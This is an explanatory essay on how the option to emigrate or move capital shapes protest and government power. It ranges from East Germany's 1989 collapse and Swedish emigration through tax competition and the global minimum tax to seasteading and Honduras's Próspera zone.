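In 1989 emigration and protest in East Germany grew together. Hungary began to open its border with Austria in May, which gave East Germans their first good way out since their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In Leipzig, people waiting for permission to emigrate gathered outside the Nikolaikirche church and chanted "We want out". On 4 September, according to *Albert Hirschman on Liberalism and Nationalism*, someone shouted "I'm staying here" in reply for the first time. Activists later told Hirschman that the reply could mean "we are staying although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us". The demonstrations grew, and in November the government opened the Wall.

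In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) concluded that emigration and protest had together brought down the East German regime. He had previously treated them mainly as alternatives. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, had already pointed out that the events in East Germany contradicted this earlier view.

Large-scale emigration can encourage protest by showing those who remain how many others are unhappy. But it also removes friends and colleagues who might have protested with them. In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), the sociologist Steven Pfaff argues that emigration encouraged protest up to a certain level and weakened it beyond that. He and Hyojoung Kim had tested the idea in a 2003 article on emigration and protest across East German districts.

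Some emigration can help a protest succeed where more would not. Suppose a demonstration in a town needs 30 people to be safe, and 25 are willing to join. If 5 of them emigrate and news of their departure leads 15 neighbours to join, 35 people turn out. If 20 emigrate and 20 neighbours join, only 25 turn out and the demonstration fails.

East Germany's government had more to fear from emigration than almost any other, because its citizens could move to a richer country where people spoke their language and the state treated them as its own citizens. A country whose people would be foreigners abroad, with no right to work, could lose far fewer of them before the border closed again.

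### A game between a citizen and a government

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) uses game theory to work out when a government will respond to a complaint. In the game, the government has already taken something worth 1 from a citizen, for example by raising a tax or removing a civil right. She can leave, accept the loss or protest. Leaving is worth E to her, and protesting lowers her payoff by c. Keeping her is worth L to the government, including the value of her taxes, work and political support.

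```
Citizen
|-- leaves                  citizen E,      government 1
|-- accepts the loss        citizen 0,      government 1 + L
|-- protests
    Government
    |-- gives way           citizen 1 - c,  government L
    |-- ignores her
        Citizen
        |-- leaves          citizen E - c,  government 1
        |-- stays           citizen -c,     government 1 + L
```

Solving the game starts with the last decision. A citizen whose protest has failed leaves if E is greater than 0, since she has incurred the cost of protesting either way. If the government expects her to stay, it ignores her, because it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way. If it expects her to leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1.

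Clark and colleagues call a government dependent on a citizen if L is greater than 1, and autonomous otherwise. The citizen knows how the government will react, so she protests only if it will give way and the result is worth at least as much to her as leaving. That result is worth 1 − c, where c is what she loses by protesting. The table gives the outcomes when c is 0.3.

| Value of leaving, E | Dependent government, L = 2 | Autonomous government, L = 0.5 |
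|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | She accepts the loss and gets 0 | She accepts the loss and gets 0 |
| 0.4 | She protests, the government gives way, and she gets 0.7 | She leaves and gets 0.4 |
| 0.8 | She leaves and gets 0.8 | She leaves and gets 0.8 |

A credible option to leave gets a citizen a response only if the government depends on her. An autonomous government would rather keep what it took and let her go, so her exit lets her escape but does not discipline the government. A very good exit option can also prevent reform (bottom row), because she leaves a government that would have given in. Clark and colleagues think this is why rich people under repressive governments often leave without trying to change anything.

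In the extended model, the government first decides whether to take a benefit from citizens. An autonomous government always does. A dependent government takes it from citizens who cannot leave but not from those who can, because it would end up worse off when they either left or protested until it gave the benefit back. The citizens with the most influence therefore never need to protest.

This makes a lack of protest hard to interpret. Most East Germans accepted the regime's demands for decades, and most observers thought the regime was stable and did not need its citizens' support. In Clark and colleagues' interpretation, the regime had depended on its citizens all along but could ignore them as long as they could not leave.

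A government may not know which protesters could leave. If it thinks enough of them could, it may give way to all of them, including those who cannot. The option to leave can also protect people who lack it in this way, much as less mobile subjects gained when a ruler had to charge everyone the same.

In the game, the government never responds to a citizen who has no exit option. Clark and colleagues define exit broadly enough to include voting against the government. If exit meant only emigration, the claim would be wrong, because people who cannot emigrate have sometimes overthrown their rulers or won concessions by going on strike. The game also has only one citizen, so it leaves out the effect Pfaff studied, in which one person's departure changes whether others protest.

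### Swedish emigration and the labour movement

About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, most of them to the United States. This equaled a quarter of Sweden's average population over the period. Politicians and employers worried about the loss and repeatedly proposed restrictions, but parliament never adopted them. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2018) compared Swedish municipalities to find out how emigration affected politics in the places people left.

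Poverty or a harsh local elite could have caused both emigration and protest, so directly comparing the two across places would be misleading. Karadja and Prawitz therefore looked for emigration that had begun for an unrelated reason. Severe frosts ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867, and 200,000 people left in the wave of emigration from 1867 to 1879. Leaving was cheaper for people near one of the two main emigration ports. If two places had equally bad frosts, the one nearer a port should have lost more people.

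The early difference in emigration lasted for decades because emigrants helped friends and relatives to follow. Karadja and Prawitz used only this extra emigration in their estimates, and controlled separately for the effects of frost and of living near a port. As a check, they repeated the analysis with cold spells outside the growing season, which would not have damaged crops. These had no effect on emigration or politics.

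Places with more emigration had more trade union and Social Democratic Party members from 1900 onwards, and more people there joined the general strike of 1909. Turnout and support for left-wing parties were higher in national elections between 1911 and 1921. Their local governments spent more per person on welfare, even before 1919, while local voting rules still favoured the wealthy. After 1919 they were more likely to replace direct democracy with elected representatives, which made it harder for local elites to dominate decisions.

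The option to emigrate may have made it safer to join a union. Swedish employers routinely punished union members, but a worker with relatives in America had somewhere to go if he lost his job. Some unions encouraged emigration. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* gives the same explanation, that people were in a stronger position with employers at home if they had contacts who could help them find work in America. Karadja and Prawitz also found some evidence that emigration raised wages.

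They considered several other explanations. The result held even when they assumed that none of the emigrants would have joined a union, so the share of members did not rise only because non-members left. Places with more emigration did not have more members in free churches or temperance lodges, two movements with strong American influences, which suggests that the cause was not American ideas sent home by emigrants. Emigration also went with more industrial jobs, and industrial workers are easier to organise than farmhands. That cannot be the whole explanation, because union membership and strike participation were also higher per industrial worker.

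The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom disputes these results in a comment, also titled *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022). Karadja and Prawitz's method requires that frost near a port affected later politics only through emigration. Pettersson-Lidbom objects that they did not account for migration within Sweden. A ruined harvest near a port might, for example, have sent farmhands to factories in the port, changing politics in both places. He also thinks that errors in the emigration data distort the estimates. According to Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), he concludes that the findings do not hold with more suitable controls, a valid calculation of their uncertainty, or a better measure of emigration.

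These objections are serious because they concern both whether the effect exists and how large it is. The Swedish study plausibly explains how emigration could strengthen the people who stay, but it does not settle whether emigration had that effect.

Karadja and Prawitz also cite research on the American South, where most Black people could not vote. The economist Robert Margo concluded that local governments could discriminate only so far against Black families in school spending because those families could leave. Gunnar Myrdal had predicted in 1944 that Black emigration would be one of the surest ways to make white elites treat the remaining Black population with more consideration. Black families could credibly leave and Southern landowners relied on their labour, as the game requires. But better schools did not give Black Southerners a say in government, and they won the vote by other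 means.

### Emigration and collective action in Mexico

Emily Sellars, a political scientist, found in a 2019 article that emigration from Mexico weakened collective action there. Karadja and Prawitz cite a similar finding by Anelli and Peri, that emigration from Italy during the Great Recession held back political change there.

Emigration could have strengthened protest in Sweden and weakened it in Mexico if protesters in the two countries wanted different things. A worker who wins a pay rise benefits at once, and he loses little by joining a union if he can go abroad when his employer dismisses him. A campaign to redistribute land or replace a government may take years and mostly benefits people who are still there when it succeeds, so someone who expects to leave next year has little reason to take risks for it. Even people who plan to stay may hold back if they think their allies will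 leave.

The effect of emigration also depends on who the opponent is. An employer who is short of workers needs them, but a landlord or ruler facing a revolt may be relieved to see the rebels go.

The effect may also change with time. Emigration removes supporters immediately, but emigrants take years to find jobs, save money and become useful contacts for people at home. Karadja and Prawitz measured union membership more than thirty years after the frosts. Emigration may have weakened organising around 1870, when groups had just lost members to America.

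### How rulers control emigration

Rulers usually want some people to stay and others to leave. In the game, L is high for a doctor the government paid to train and low for a dissident, so the government gains most if it can keep the doctor from leaving while letting the dissident go.

East Germany first tried to stop nearly all emigration. Lueders's *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* reports that the country lost about 250,000 people a year in its early years, many of them young and well educated. It made emigration illegal in 1952, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin. In 1953 alone, 331,390 people arrived in West Germany, according to *East-West German Immigration Statistics (1962–1990)*, from the GHDI collection of historical documents. After the government built the Wall, emigration fell to 25,000 to 40,000 people a year.

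Keeping a border closed takes more force when life on the other side improves. *Why Did East Germany Deter Emigration Through Imprisonment?*, PoliSciData's summary of research using records for different occupations, reports that East Germany imprisoned more people for trying to leave when economic prospects in West Germany improved. In terms of the bargaining model, the government responded to a rise in w by raising c.

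Lueders cites data showing that 79% of today's autocracies restrict their citizens' freedom to travel or move abroad, compared with 4% of democracies. Many of these autocracies require an exit visa, which lets officials decide case by case who may leave.

Exit visas also help a government find its opponents. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, studied more than 500 randomly chosen applications to leave East Germany. The government was more likely to approve applicants who had taken part in opposition, but also more likely to spy on or imprison them. It let pensioners go more readily than professionals, whose work it needed.

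If opposition had led straight to a visa, everyone who wanted to emigrate would have had a reason to join it, so the government had a reason to punish even people it was willing to release. Officials usually rejected a first application, and applicants could lose their jobs or university places. Only very determined people kept applying, and these were the people the government most wanted to be rid of.

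Cuba has used emigration in a similar way. In 1980 Fidel Castro allowed people to leave by boat from the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 went to the United States within a few months. The government called the emigrants worthless to the revolution and also put some prisoners on the boats.

Michael Miller and Margaret Peters compared autocracies over half a century in a 2020 article. They found that autocrats restrict emigration more when their citizens would mostly go to democracies, where emigrants may pick up ideas and contacts that threaten the regime. Autocrats allow more emigration when people would leave mainly for work, since these emigrants may send money home. This suggests that rulers are most likely to block the emigration that would most weaken their power.

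Allowing opponents to emigrate can also create new opponents. In 1983 East Germany needed loans from West Germany, which asked for easier emigration in return. The Soviet Union was also pressing East Germany to make humanitarian concessions. The East German government allowed people with relatives abroad to apply to leave, and first applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Time's *East Germany*, a 1984 news report, lists 25,400 exit visas in the first four months of that year, then a sudden cut from 9,800 in April to 1,100 in May. About 65,200 more people left over 1984 and 1985 than in two ordinary years.

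Lueders compared later crime in counties that had lost many people with that in counties that had lost few. In the first year, ordinary crime fell by about 6% in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, and illegal attempts to cross the border fell by about 15%, apparently because troublemakers had left. But from 1987 attempts to cross the border rose sharply in the same counties, and petitions about exit visas rose by about half. An internal government report estimated that each approved departure produced one or two new applicants.

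The fall in ordinary crime disappears when Lueders measures it per person, so it may only reflect the fact that fewer people lived there. The later rise in border crossings is more robust because it appears in every version of the test. It shows that emigration made more people want to emigrate, but not that it made those who wanted to stay more willing to demand reform. However, visa applicants had learned that open defiance improved their chances, and people still waiting for permission to leave started the chant outside the Nikolaikirche.

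## Competition between governments for people and capital

People leaving East Germany had one obvious destination. If people can instead choose among many governments, none of which can close its border, those governments may have to compete for residents as shops compete for customers. The economist Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) sets out the conditions under which this competition would work almost perfectly.

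### Tiebout's model

A government cannot easily find out how much people value police, parks or schools, because anyone who expects to be charged according to their answer has a reason to understate it and let others pay. Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had concluded that no market could solve this problem. Tiebout replied that local services are different because people can move. A family that chooses a town with good schools and high taxes shows that it wants the schools enough to pay for them.

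His model rests on seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely and go wherever the taxes and services suit them best.
2. They know how towns differ.
3. They have many towns to choose from.
4. They do not need to live near a job. Tiebout suggested imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
5. No town's services help or harm its neighbours.
6. Each set of services has an ideal number of residents, at which the cost per person is lowest. A town with a short beach, for example, cannot double in size without crowding it.
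7. Towns below their ideal size try to attract people, and towns above it try to shed them.

People then sort themselves into towns that offer roughly what they want. This is mostly the escape effect, since the towns in the model do not adjust to residents' preferences. Tiebout mentions the disciplining effect in a footnote, saying that a city manager whose town has higher taxes than similar towns will soon be out of a job. Residents can easily compare towns because other towns' costs are public.

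Later economists found that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, proved a rigorous version, but only by assuming that local public goods behave essentially like private ones. With more general assumptions, people might never settle into a stable pattern, or might settle into a wasteful one. Calabrese, Epple and Romano found that when towns fund services with property taxes, a central government is often more efficient, because poorer households move into rich towns, live in small homes and pay little for the services they use.

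Competition between towns gives rich towns a reason to keep poorer people out. Tiebout mentioned zoning laws and implicit agreements among estate agents as ways for a town to stay at its ideal size. In the United States in 1956, estate agents often used such agreements to exclude Black families. Having many towns to choose from doesn't give a family an exit option if no better town will admit them.

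### Why mobile residents do not fully restrain a government

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan used Tiebout's idea to argue that the ability to move can protect people from the state. They assumed that a government tries to collect as much revenue as it can, whatever its citizens want. If people and businesses can easily move, such a government cannot charge them much more than its services are worth. Brennan and Buchanan therefore wanted many small governments to do most of the taxing, and saw competition between them as a partial substitute for constitutional limits on taxes. They distrusted agreements between governments to share or harmonise taxes, which they compared to cartels.

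Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz replied in *The Implications of Competition among Jurisdictions* (1981) that people who leave cannot take land with them. Suppose that families can move for free between a hundred towns, and that in any of them they can rent a certain kind of house, with good local services, for a total of 20,000 a year. Of this, 10,000 covers the building and its upkeep, 4,000 is local tax that pays for the services, and 6,000 is rent for the land.

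One town now raises its tax to 7,000 and wastes the extra 3,000. Its tenants will not pay 23,000 when they can pay 20,000 elsewhere, so landlords have to cut their rents by 3,000. No family leaves, and the government keeps the money. It can go on raising the tax until it reaches 10,000, at which point the land earns nothing. Beyond that, landlords could not afford to maintain the buildings, and people would leave.

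The tenants are fully protected, and the landowners bear the whole cost. A family that owns its home is a landowner too, and it cannot avoid the loss by selling. At an interest rate of 5%, an extra tax of 3,000 a year lowers the price a buyer will pay by 60,000, so the family loses the same amount whether it stays or leaves. More towns would not remove the problem, because each one would still control its own land. Epple and Zelenitz concluded that competition limits what a government can take, but that residents also need politics, or what Hirschman called voice.

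### Europe's rival states

Hume doubted that a poor peasant could leave his country, but he thought Europe's division into many states had helped learning and checked the power of rulers. Modern historians have developed this idea. Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that rulers with neighbouring rivals had to restrain themselves or lose taxpayers and capital. Joel Mokyr argued in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that no ruler could suppress a discovery across the continent, because a writer in trouble with one government could publish under another. Walter Scheidel added in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that military competition pushed states to improve their institutions.

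*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tested a common explanation for why Europe stayed divided while China became one empire. Jared Diamond argued that mountains, forests and an indented coast made Europe hard to unite. Critics pointed out that China is more mountainous. About a third of its historical farming region lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe.

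Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of about a day's walk. In their simulation, every hexagon is an independent state in 1000 BCE. Wars break out between neighbours, most often over good farmland, and the winner takes a hexagon from the loser. If the two states' farmland can produce Y₁ and Y₂, the first wins with probability

Y₁ / (Y₁ + Y₂) × 1 / (1 + d),

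where d is the difficulty of the terrain. A state with three times its neighbour's output wins 75% of its wars on easy ground, where d is 0. In very rugged country d is 2, so the same state wins only 25%, and two-thirds of the wars end with no land changing hands. Wars across the sea are rarer, and border areas can break away.

The researchers ran the simulation 30 times, ending each run in the year 1500. They measured unity with an index that equals 1 if a single state holds a whole region and 0.2 if five equal states share it. China's index passed 0.5 by about 500 CE and was close to 1 by 1500, when Europe's was still around 0.2.

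When the researchers removed the obstacles to conquest from the map, an empire from eastern Europe united the continent a few centuries after China unified. Making farmland equally good everywhere, with the obstacles still in place, hardly changed the results. China and Europe unified at a similar pace only when the researchers removed both the obstacles and the differences in farmland. The location of mountains therefore matters more than their number. Europe's mountains separate Italy and Spain from France, while China's lie mostly outside the great northern plain from which its early states expanded.

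The simulation is good evidence about why Europe was divided, although states in Africa and the Americas grew more slowly than it predicts. It doesn't include emigration or taxes, so it cannot show that division made rulers behave better.

The historical evidence that competition between governments limits their power is mixed. In 1685 Louis XIV withdrew the legal protection of France's Protestants and forbade them to leave. Well over 100,000 fled anyway to England, the Dutch Republic and the German states, and the ruler of Brandenburg offered them land and tax relief. Rival states protected the people who escaped but did much less for those who stayed. France did not restore Protestants' civil rights until 1787, a century after losing many of its skilled craftsmen and merchants.

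Rival states also fought each other. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. Moscow bound its peasants to the land to support the soldiers it needed for wars with its rivals. In Philip Hoffman's account, constant fighting eliminated weaker states and made the survivors much better at war. They used this advantage to build empires overseas, where they ruled people who could not move to a rival. Competition between rulers can therefore protect some of their subjects while making each ruler more dangerous to everyone else.

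### How mobile wealth won a say in government

Kings in medieval England and France shared power with assemblies. In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued that the kings did so because they needed money for wars and some of the wealth they wanted to tax could be moved.

In Bates and Lien's model, a ruler gives the most weight to the wishes of people whose taxable wealth shrinks most when he taxes it. Suppose landowners and merchants are two groups with taxable wealth of 1,000 each, and the king raises the tax rate from 10% to 20%. The landowners can't move their land, so he collects 200 from them instead of 100. The merchants hide or send abroad half of their goods, so he still collects 100 from them. If he wants more, he needs their cooperation, and they will ask for something in return, such as a say in whether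 he goes to war.

The option to leave can therefore give people a political voice, and an assembly may survive after the wealth that first gave it influence is no longer mobile. But the bargain favours owners of mobile property, and a serf who could not leave had nothing comparable to offer. In this account, representation begins as a privilege of people whose assets a king cannot easily seize, and others have to win it another way.

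### Profits that leave without the company

Capital is now much easier to move than most workers. Between 1985 and 2018, the global average corporate tax rate fell from 49% to 24%. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, give competition between governments as one reason.

A company can often move its profits to another country while its workers, customers and buildings stay where they are. If it registers its brand in a low-tax country, its German branch can pay a large fee to use the name, which reduces its taxable profit in Germany. In the bargaining model, c is very low for such a company because it still uses German roads and courts after moving its profits.

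Tørsløv and colleagues estimated how much profit leaves in this way by comparing foreign and local companies in tax havens. Local companies there made about $30 to $40 in profit for each $100 they paid in wages, while foreign companies in Ireland reported $800. Differences in how much capital the companies used could explain at most a tenth of the excess. They estimated from such gaps that multinationals moved 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries, or about $616 billion, to havens in 2015. American companies shifted more than half of their foreign profits and other companies about a quarter. Without the shifting, recorded profits would have been about 20% higher in high-tax European Union countries, 10% higher in the United States and 5% higher in developing countries.

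The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that favours lower taxes, objected that the study confuses ordinary competition between developed countries with tax evasion. It said this was like treating rich New Yorkers who move to Florida the same as people who shelter income in the Cayman Islands. The distinction matters because much profit shifting is legal. But someone who moves to Florida stops using New York's schools and streets, whereas Tørsløv and colleagues were trying to measure profits that had moved without the business that earned them.

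An international campaign against profit shifting had little visible effect at first. Wier and Zucman found in *Global Profit Shifting, 1975–2019* that the share of multinational profits booked in tax havens stayed at about 37% from 2015 to 2019.

Few businesses can lower their taxes by shifting profits abroad. According to a review by the development research centre IGC (2024), most companies are small and have no foreign branches, and most multinationals do not shift profits either; a few very large ones account for most of the shifting. A local bakery therefore pays the full tax rate while competing for staff and premises with a coffee chain that may pay less.

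### Whether rich people move to avoid tax

Rich people are less mobile than their money. *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (Young et al., 2016) used tax returns to track American millionaires' moves between states. About 2.4% of millionaires moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the general population. Those who moved tended to choose states with lower taxes, especially Florida, but too few moved to cost high-tax states much revenue. Many rich people have businesses, clients and families where they live, which makes it harder for them to leave.

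Some groups respond much more to taxes than settled millionaires do. In the early 1990s Denmark began letting foreigners who took highly paid jobs there pay a low flat tax for a few years. Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported in 2014 that the number of foreigners earning enough to qualify roughly doubled relative to the number earning slightly too little. Foreign professionals deciding where to take their next job have few ties to any one country, which can explain why they respond more.

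The Danish scheme let the government tax mobile people at a lower rate than everyone else. Denmark could offer foreign engineers a low rate without lowering the rate for Danish nurses, so the nurses gained nothing directly from the competition for engineers.

### The 15% minimum tax

Governments have tried to reduce what large companies gain by moving to low-tax countries. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million. If such a group pays 5% on €100 million of profit in a low-tax country, it owes a further €10 million, before an allowance for real investment and staff there. The low-tax country can collect this itself. If it does not, the country where the group has its headquarters can, and failing that, other countries where the group operates. A low-tax country therefore gains little by charging these groups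 less than 15%, because another government can collect the difference.

The agreement reduces the reward for shifting profits but does not eliminate it. A company that pays 25% at home used to save €25 on every €100 it moved to a country with no tax. If the minimum applies in full, it saves €10.

The United States withdrew from the global minimum tax agreement in January 2025, and Congress considered extra taxes on people and companies from countries that applied the last-resort rule to American groups. According to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*, a compromise in January 2026 lets groups with American headquarters opt out of top-up taxes collected by other groups' home countries or under the last-resort rule. They must still pay any top-up tax that a country charges on profits booked within its borders. As of September 2026, the agreement has survived and several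 countries are still putting its rules into force, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*.

American companies also pay a minimum tax to their own government. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, put the rate on their offshore income at 14% or more, compared with nothing before 2018. But the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency, points out that the American tax applies to a company's total foreign profits, so a company can offset profits from a haven against profits from a high-tax country. The international rules do not allow this. The compromise matters because American companies account for about half of all the profits shifted to havens. Governments are due to review it by 2029.

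Some low-tax countries now collect the top-up tax themselves. Ireland expects €5 billion from it in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Saudi Arabia will introduce its own version in January 2027, Ata (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*.

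The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates the agreement, estimates that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, its first year. That was 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue, according to Euronext's *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue not job losses*. The OECD (2026) compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it. The larger companies' tax rates rose, but it found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment.

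Adam Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, is more critical in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*. He notes that the revenue was about a third of what the OECD had forecast in 2023, and that only about 55 of the original 140 jurisdictions had started to apply the rules. He also argues, rightly, that one year is too short to judge the effect on investment. Using other estimates of how companies respond to tax, he calculates that investment will eventually fall by about 8%, but this is a projection rather than an observed result.

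### When only the rich can leave

Exit options limit what a government takes from everyone when everyone can use them, but when only the rich can, they may just shift taxes onto other people. Suppose a country has 100 in profits and 200 in wages, and its government taxes both at 30% to spend 90. Owners then threaten to move their profits abroad unless the tax rate on profits falls to 15%. If the government agrees, it loses 15 in revenue. It can then cut spending to 75, or keep spending 90 by raising the tax on wages to 37.5%.

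The owners keep 85 instead of 70 either way. If the government cuts spending, exit has made the state smaller. If it raises the tax on wages, the state stays the same size and workers keep 125 instead of 140. If workers could also leave for a country with a 15% tax, the government would have to manage on revenue of 45 or provide services that made the higher rate worth paying.

Owners can use the extra money to buy more assets or political influence, and Bates and Lien's argument suggests that a government afraid of losing their capital will listen to them even if they don't buy influence. Exit can then limit the state while concentrating economic power, and some political power, in private hands. It is harder to tell how far this has happened. Tørsløv and colleagues found that the share of corporate income going to capital rose by about 4 percentage points in high-tax EU countries between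 1985 and 2015, after correcting for shifted profits, but new technology and the growth of very large companies may explain much of that rise.

Defenders of tax competition reply that governments are more dangerous than companies, because a company cannot imprison its critics. An agreement among all the world's governments on tax rates would itself concentrate power, as Brennan and Buchanan warned. A persecuted minority needs somewhere to take its savings as well as somewhere to live. Competition has not deprived governments of revenue either. *Tax revenue* (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026) reports OECD figures showing that corporate tax rose from 12.3% of tax revenue in 2000 to an average of 17.3% in 2023, even though rates had fallen. And if high taxes discourage investment, workers pay part of the cost through lower wages.

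The revenue figures contradict the prediction that corporate tax would disappear, although governments might have collected still more from growing profits at the old rates. The fear of a cartel of governments is less justified when the minimum rate is 15%, because governments can still compete above it and it doesn't stop anyone from emigrating. The fear would be more justified if governments agreed to raise the minimum every year, or to tax people wherever they went.

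Defenders can also point out that people who can leave sometimes protect those who can't, as in the example of the ruler who had to charge all 100 subjects the same. Similarly, a general tax cut to keep businesses from leaving benefits the bakery as well as the coffee chain. Special rates for foreign professionals and private deals with large companies don't protect others in this way, and a government that can offer them has little reason to lower anyone else's taxes.

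## Founding new places to live, from charter cities to Mars

The Protestants who left France and the engineers who moved to Denmark went to countries that already existed. In *Entry Barriers and Innovation in the Market for Governance*, Patri Friedman and Brad Taylor (2011) argue that competition among a fixed set of governments does little to produce better ways of governing, and that the ability to found new governments matters more. Both worked for the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating settlements and paid for the research.

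### Why new governments might matter

Friedman and Taylor accept that governments competing for residents waste less money. But nobody knows whether a new way of governing will work until someone tries it, and established governments have good reasons not to. Officials follow settled routines, and organised groups defend the rules they benefit from. The people who could rewrite the constitution owe their power to the existing one. A national reform also exposes everyone to the risk of failure at once, as Soviet communism did. Friedman and Taylor cite Switzerland as an example of competition without new entrants. They think its 1848 constitution was very original, but that rivalry between its cantons has produced no comparable idea since.

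Trying out new rules is less risky in a new settlement because it starts small and its residents chose to come. If the rules are bad, people stay away and the experiment ends, but if they are good, the settlement grows and older governments copy it.

All thirteen American colonies limited the vote to people with property or to taxpayers. Vermont, which declared independence in 1777 and had no established government, gave the vote to every peaceable man over 21 who had lived there for a year, whatever his wealth or race. No state that later joined the Union required voters to own property. Among the original colonies, Rhode Island kept its property requirement until 1842, Virginia until 1850 and North Carolina until 1856.

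Women first gained the full vote in Wyoming in 1869, a year after it became a territory. The territory had six men for every woman, and a Cheyenne newspaper called the law "a shrewd advertising dodge". Friedman and Taylor offer a motive for extending the vote that was mostly missing from Turner's account. New states needed more people, and settlers valued the vote enough to mention it in letters to their families in the East.

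This is good evidence that new states offered generous terms to the settlers they wanted, but weaker evidence that young governments are more inventive. Among the thirteen colonies, being 17 years older went with about one step less reform on a five-step scale, but thirteen is a small sample. Friedman and Taylor also count California, Oregon and Kansas among the young states that led on women's suffrage, though these states adopted it in 1911 and 1912, at least half a century after joining the Union.

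Competition for settlers did not help people the new states did not want. Kentucky copied Vermont's voting rules in 1792 but took the vote away from Black and Native men seven years later. Almost every other state that joined the Union before 1870 barred Black men from voting, and many northerners feared that Black suffrage would attract Black migrants. Most Black men gained the vote only when the federal government intervened.

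### Settlements at sea

Existing states now claim nearly all the world's land, so Friedman looked to the ocean. He founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with the engineer Wayne Gramlich and $500,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Friedman imagined people living on floating platforms that they could detach and tow to another community, whereas the landowners in Epple and Zelenitz's argument cannot take their land with them.

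No country owns the high seas, but ships there sail under some country's flag and rely on that country for legal protection. A coastal state has jurisdiction over artificial islands within 200 nautical miles of its coast. The open ocean is also rough and expensive to build on, so settlement projects have stayed close to land and within reach of a government.

In January 2017, French Polynesia signed a preliminary agreement with the Seasteading Institute to explore a floating zone with its own rules. Many residents objected, and the government dropped the idea in 2018. In 2019, Chad Elwartowski, an American, and his partner lived for about two months in a small floating cabin some 12 nautical miles off Thailand. They had no one's permission and governed only themselves. The Thai authorities said the cabin threatened national sovereignty, an offense that can carry the death penalty. The couple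 fled, and the navy removed the cabin. In 2020, a seasteading company bought a cruise ship to moor off Panama, failed to insure it, and sold it before customers moved in.

### Próspera

Honduras gave founders far more than French Polynesia did. The economist Paul Romer had proposed that poor countries set aside land for "charter cities", new cities with rules borrowed from more successful places. Honduras amended its constitution in 2011 to allow them. Romer withdrew the next year, after the government made an agreement with investors without involving the oversight commission he was supposed to lead.

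Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an account hostile to the project, describes how Congress then got around the courts. In October 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the law violated the constitution's provisions on sovereignty and the form of government. In December Congress dismissed the four judges of the constitutional chamber who had opposed the law. In January 2013 it amended the constitution again to create very similar zones, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs, and later that year passed the detailed law.

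The first zone, Próspera, opened on the Caribbean island of Roatán in 2020, with money from venture capital funds led by Thiel, Sam Altman and others. Companies there could choose which country's regulations to follow or propose their own. Under Próspera's charter, a nine-member council makes the rules. Residents and landowners elect five members and the company behind the zone, Honduras Próspera Inc., appoints four. A decision needs six votes, so the company's appointees can block any proposal. The zone also collects taxes and sends disputes to its own arbitration service.

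In April 2022, under the new president, Xiomara Castro, Congress voted unanimously to repeal the ZEDE law. In September 2024, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the zones were unconstitutional and, by eight votes to seven, that they had been void from the start, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*.

The company had already taken Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. It argues that the law promised a transition of at least ten years and that treaties protect its rights for 50. It originally claimed $10.7 billion, nearly a third of Honduras's annual output. Honduras replied that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. Proceso Digital's *Honduras pierde primera batalla ante CIADI por demanda de Honduras Prospera Inc* reports that the tribunal rejected this argument,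 partly because the Supreme Court had already upheld the repeal and an appeal to it would have been useless.

Castro's government left ICSID in August 2024, but the case continued. Honduras rejoined on 16 August 2026 under her successor, Nasry Asfura. By then the company had cut its claim to about $1.63 billion. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) quotes an arbitration lawyer who expects a decision in 2028.

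Próspera has meanwhile kept acting as a government. On 15 September 2026 it swore in a "civil prosecutor", whose duties include forcing people to pay its taxes, according to Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026). Six days later the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint against him and the official who had sworn him in, accusing them of treason and usurping public functions. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that the company responded by proposing talks and promising to attract more than $1 billion in investment if it could reach a deal. The attorney general said he was willing to listen but had to enforce the court's ruling.

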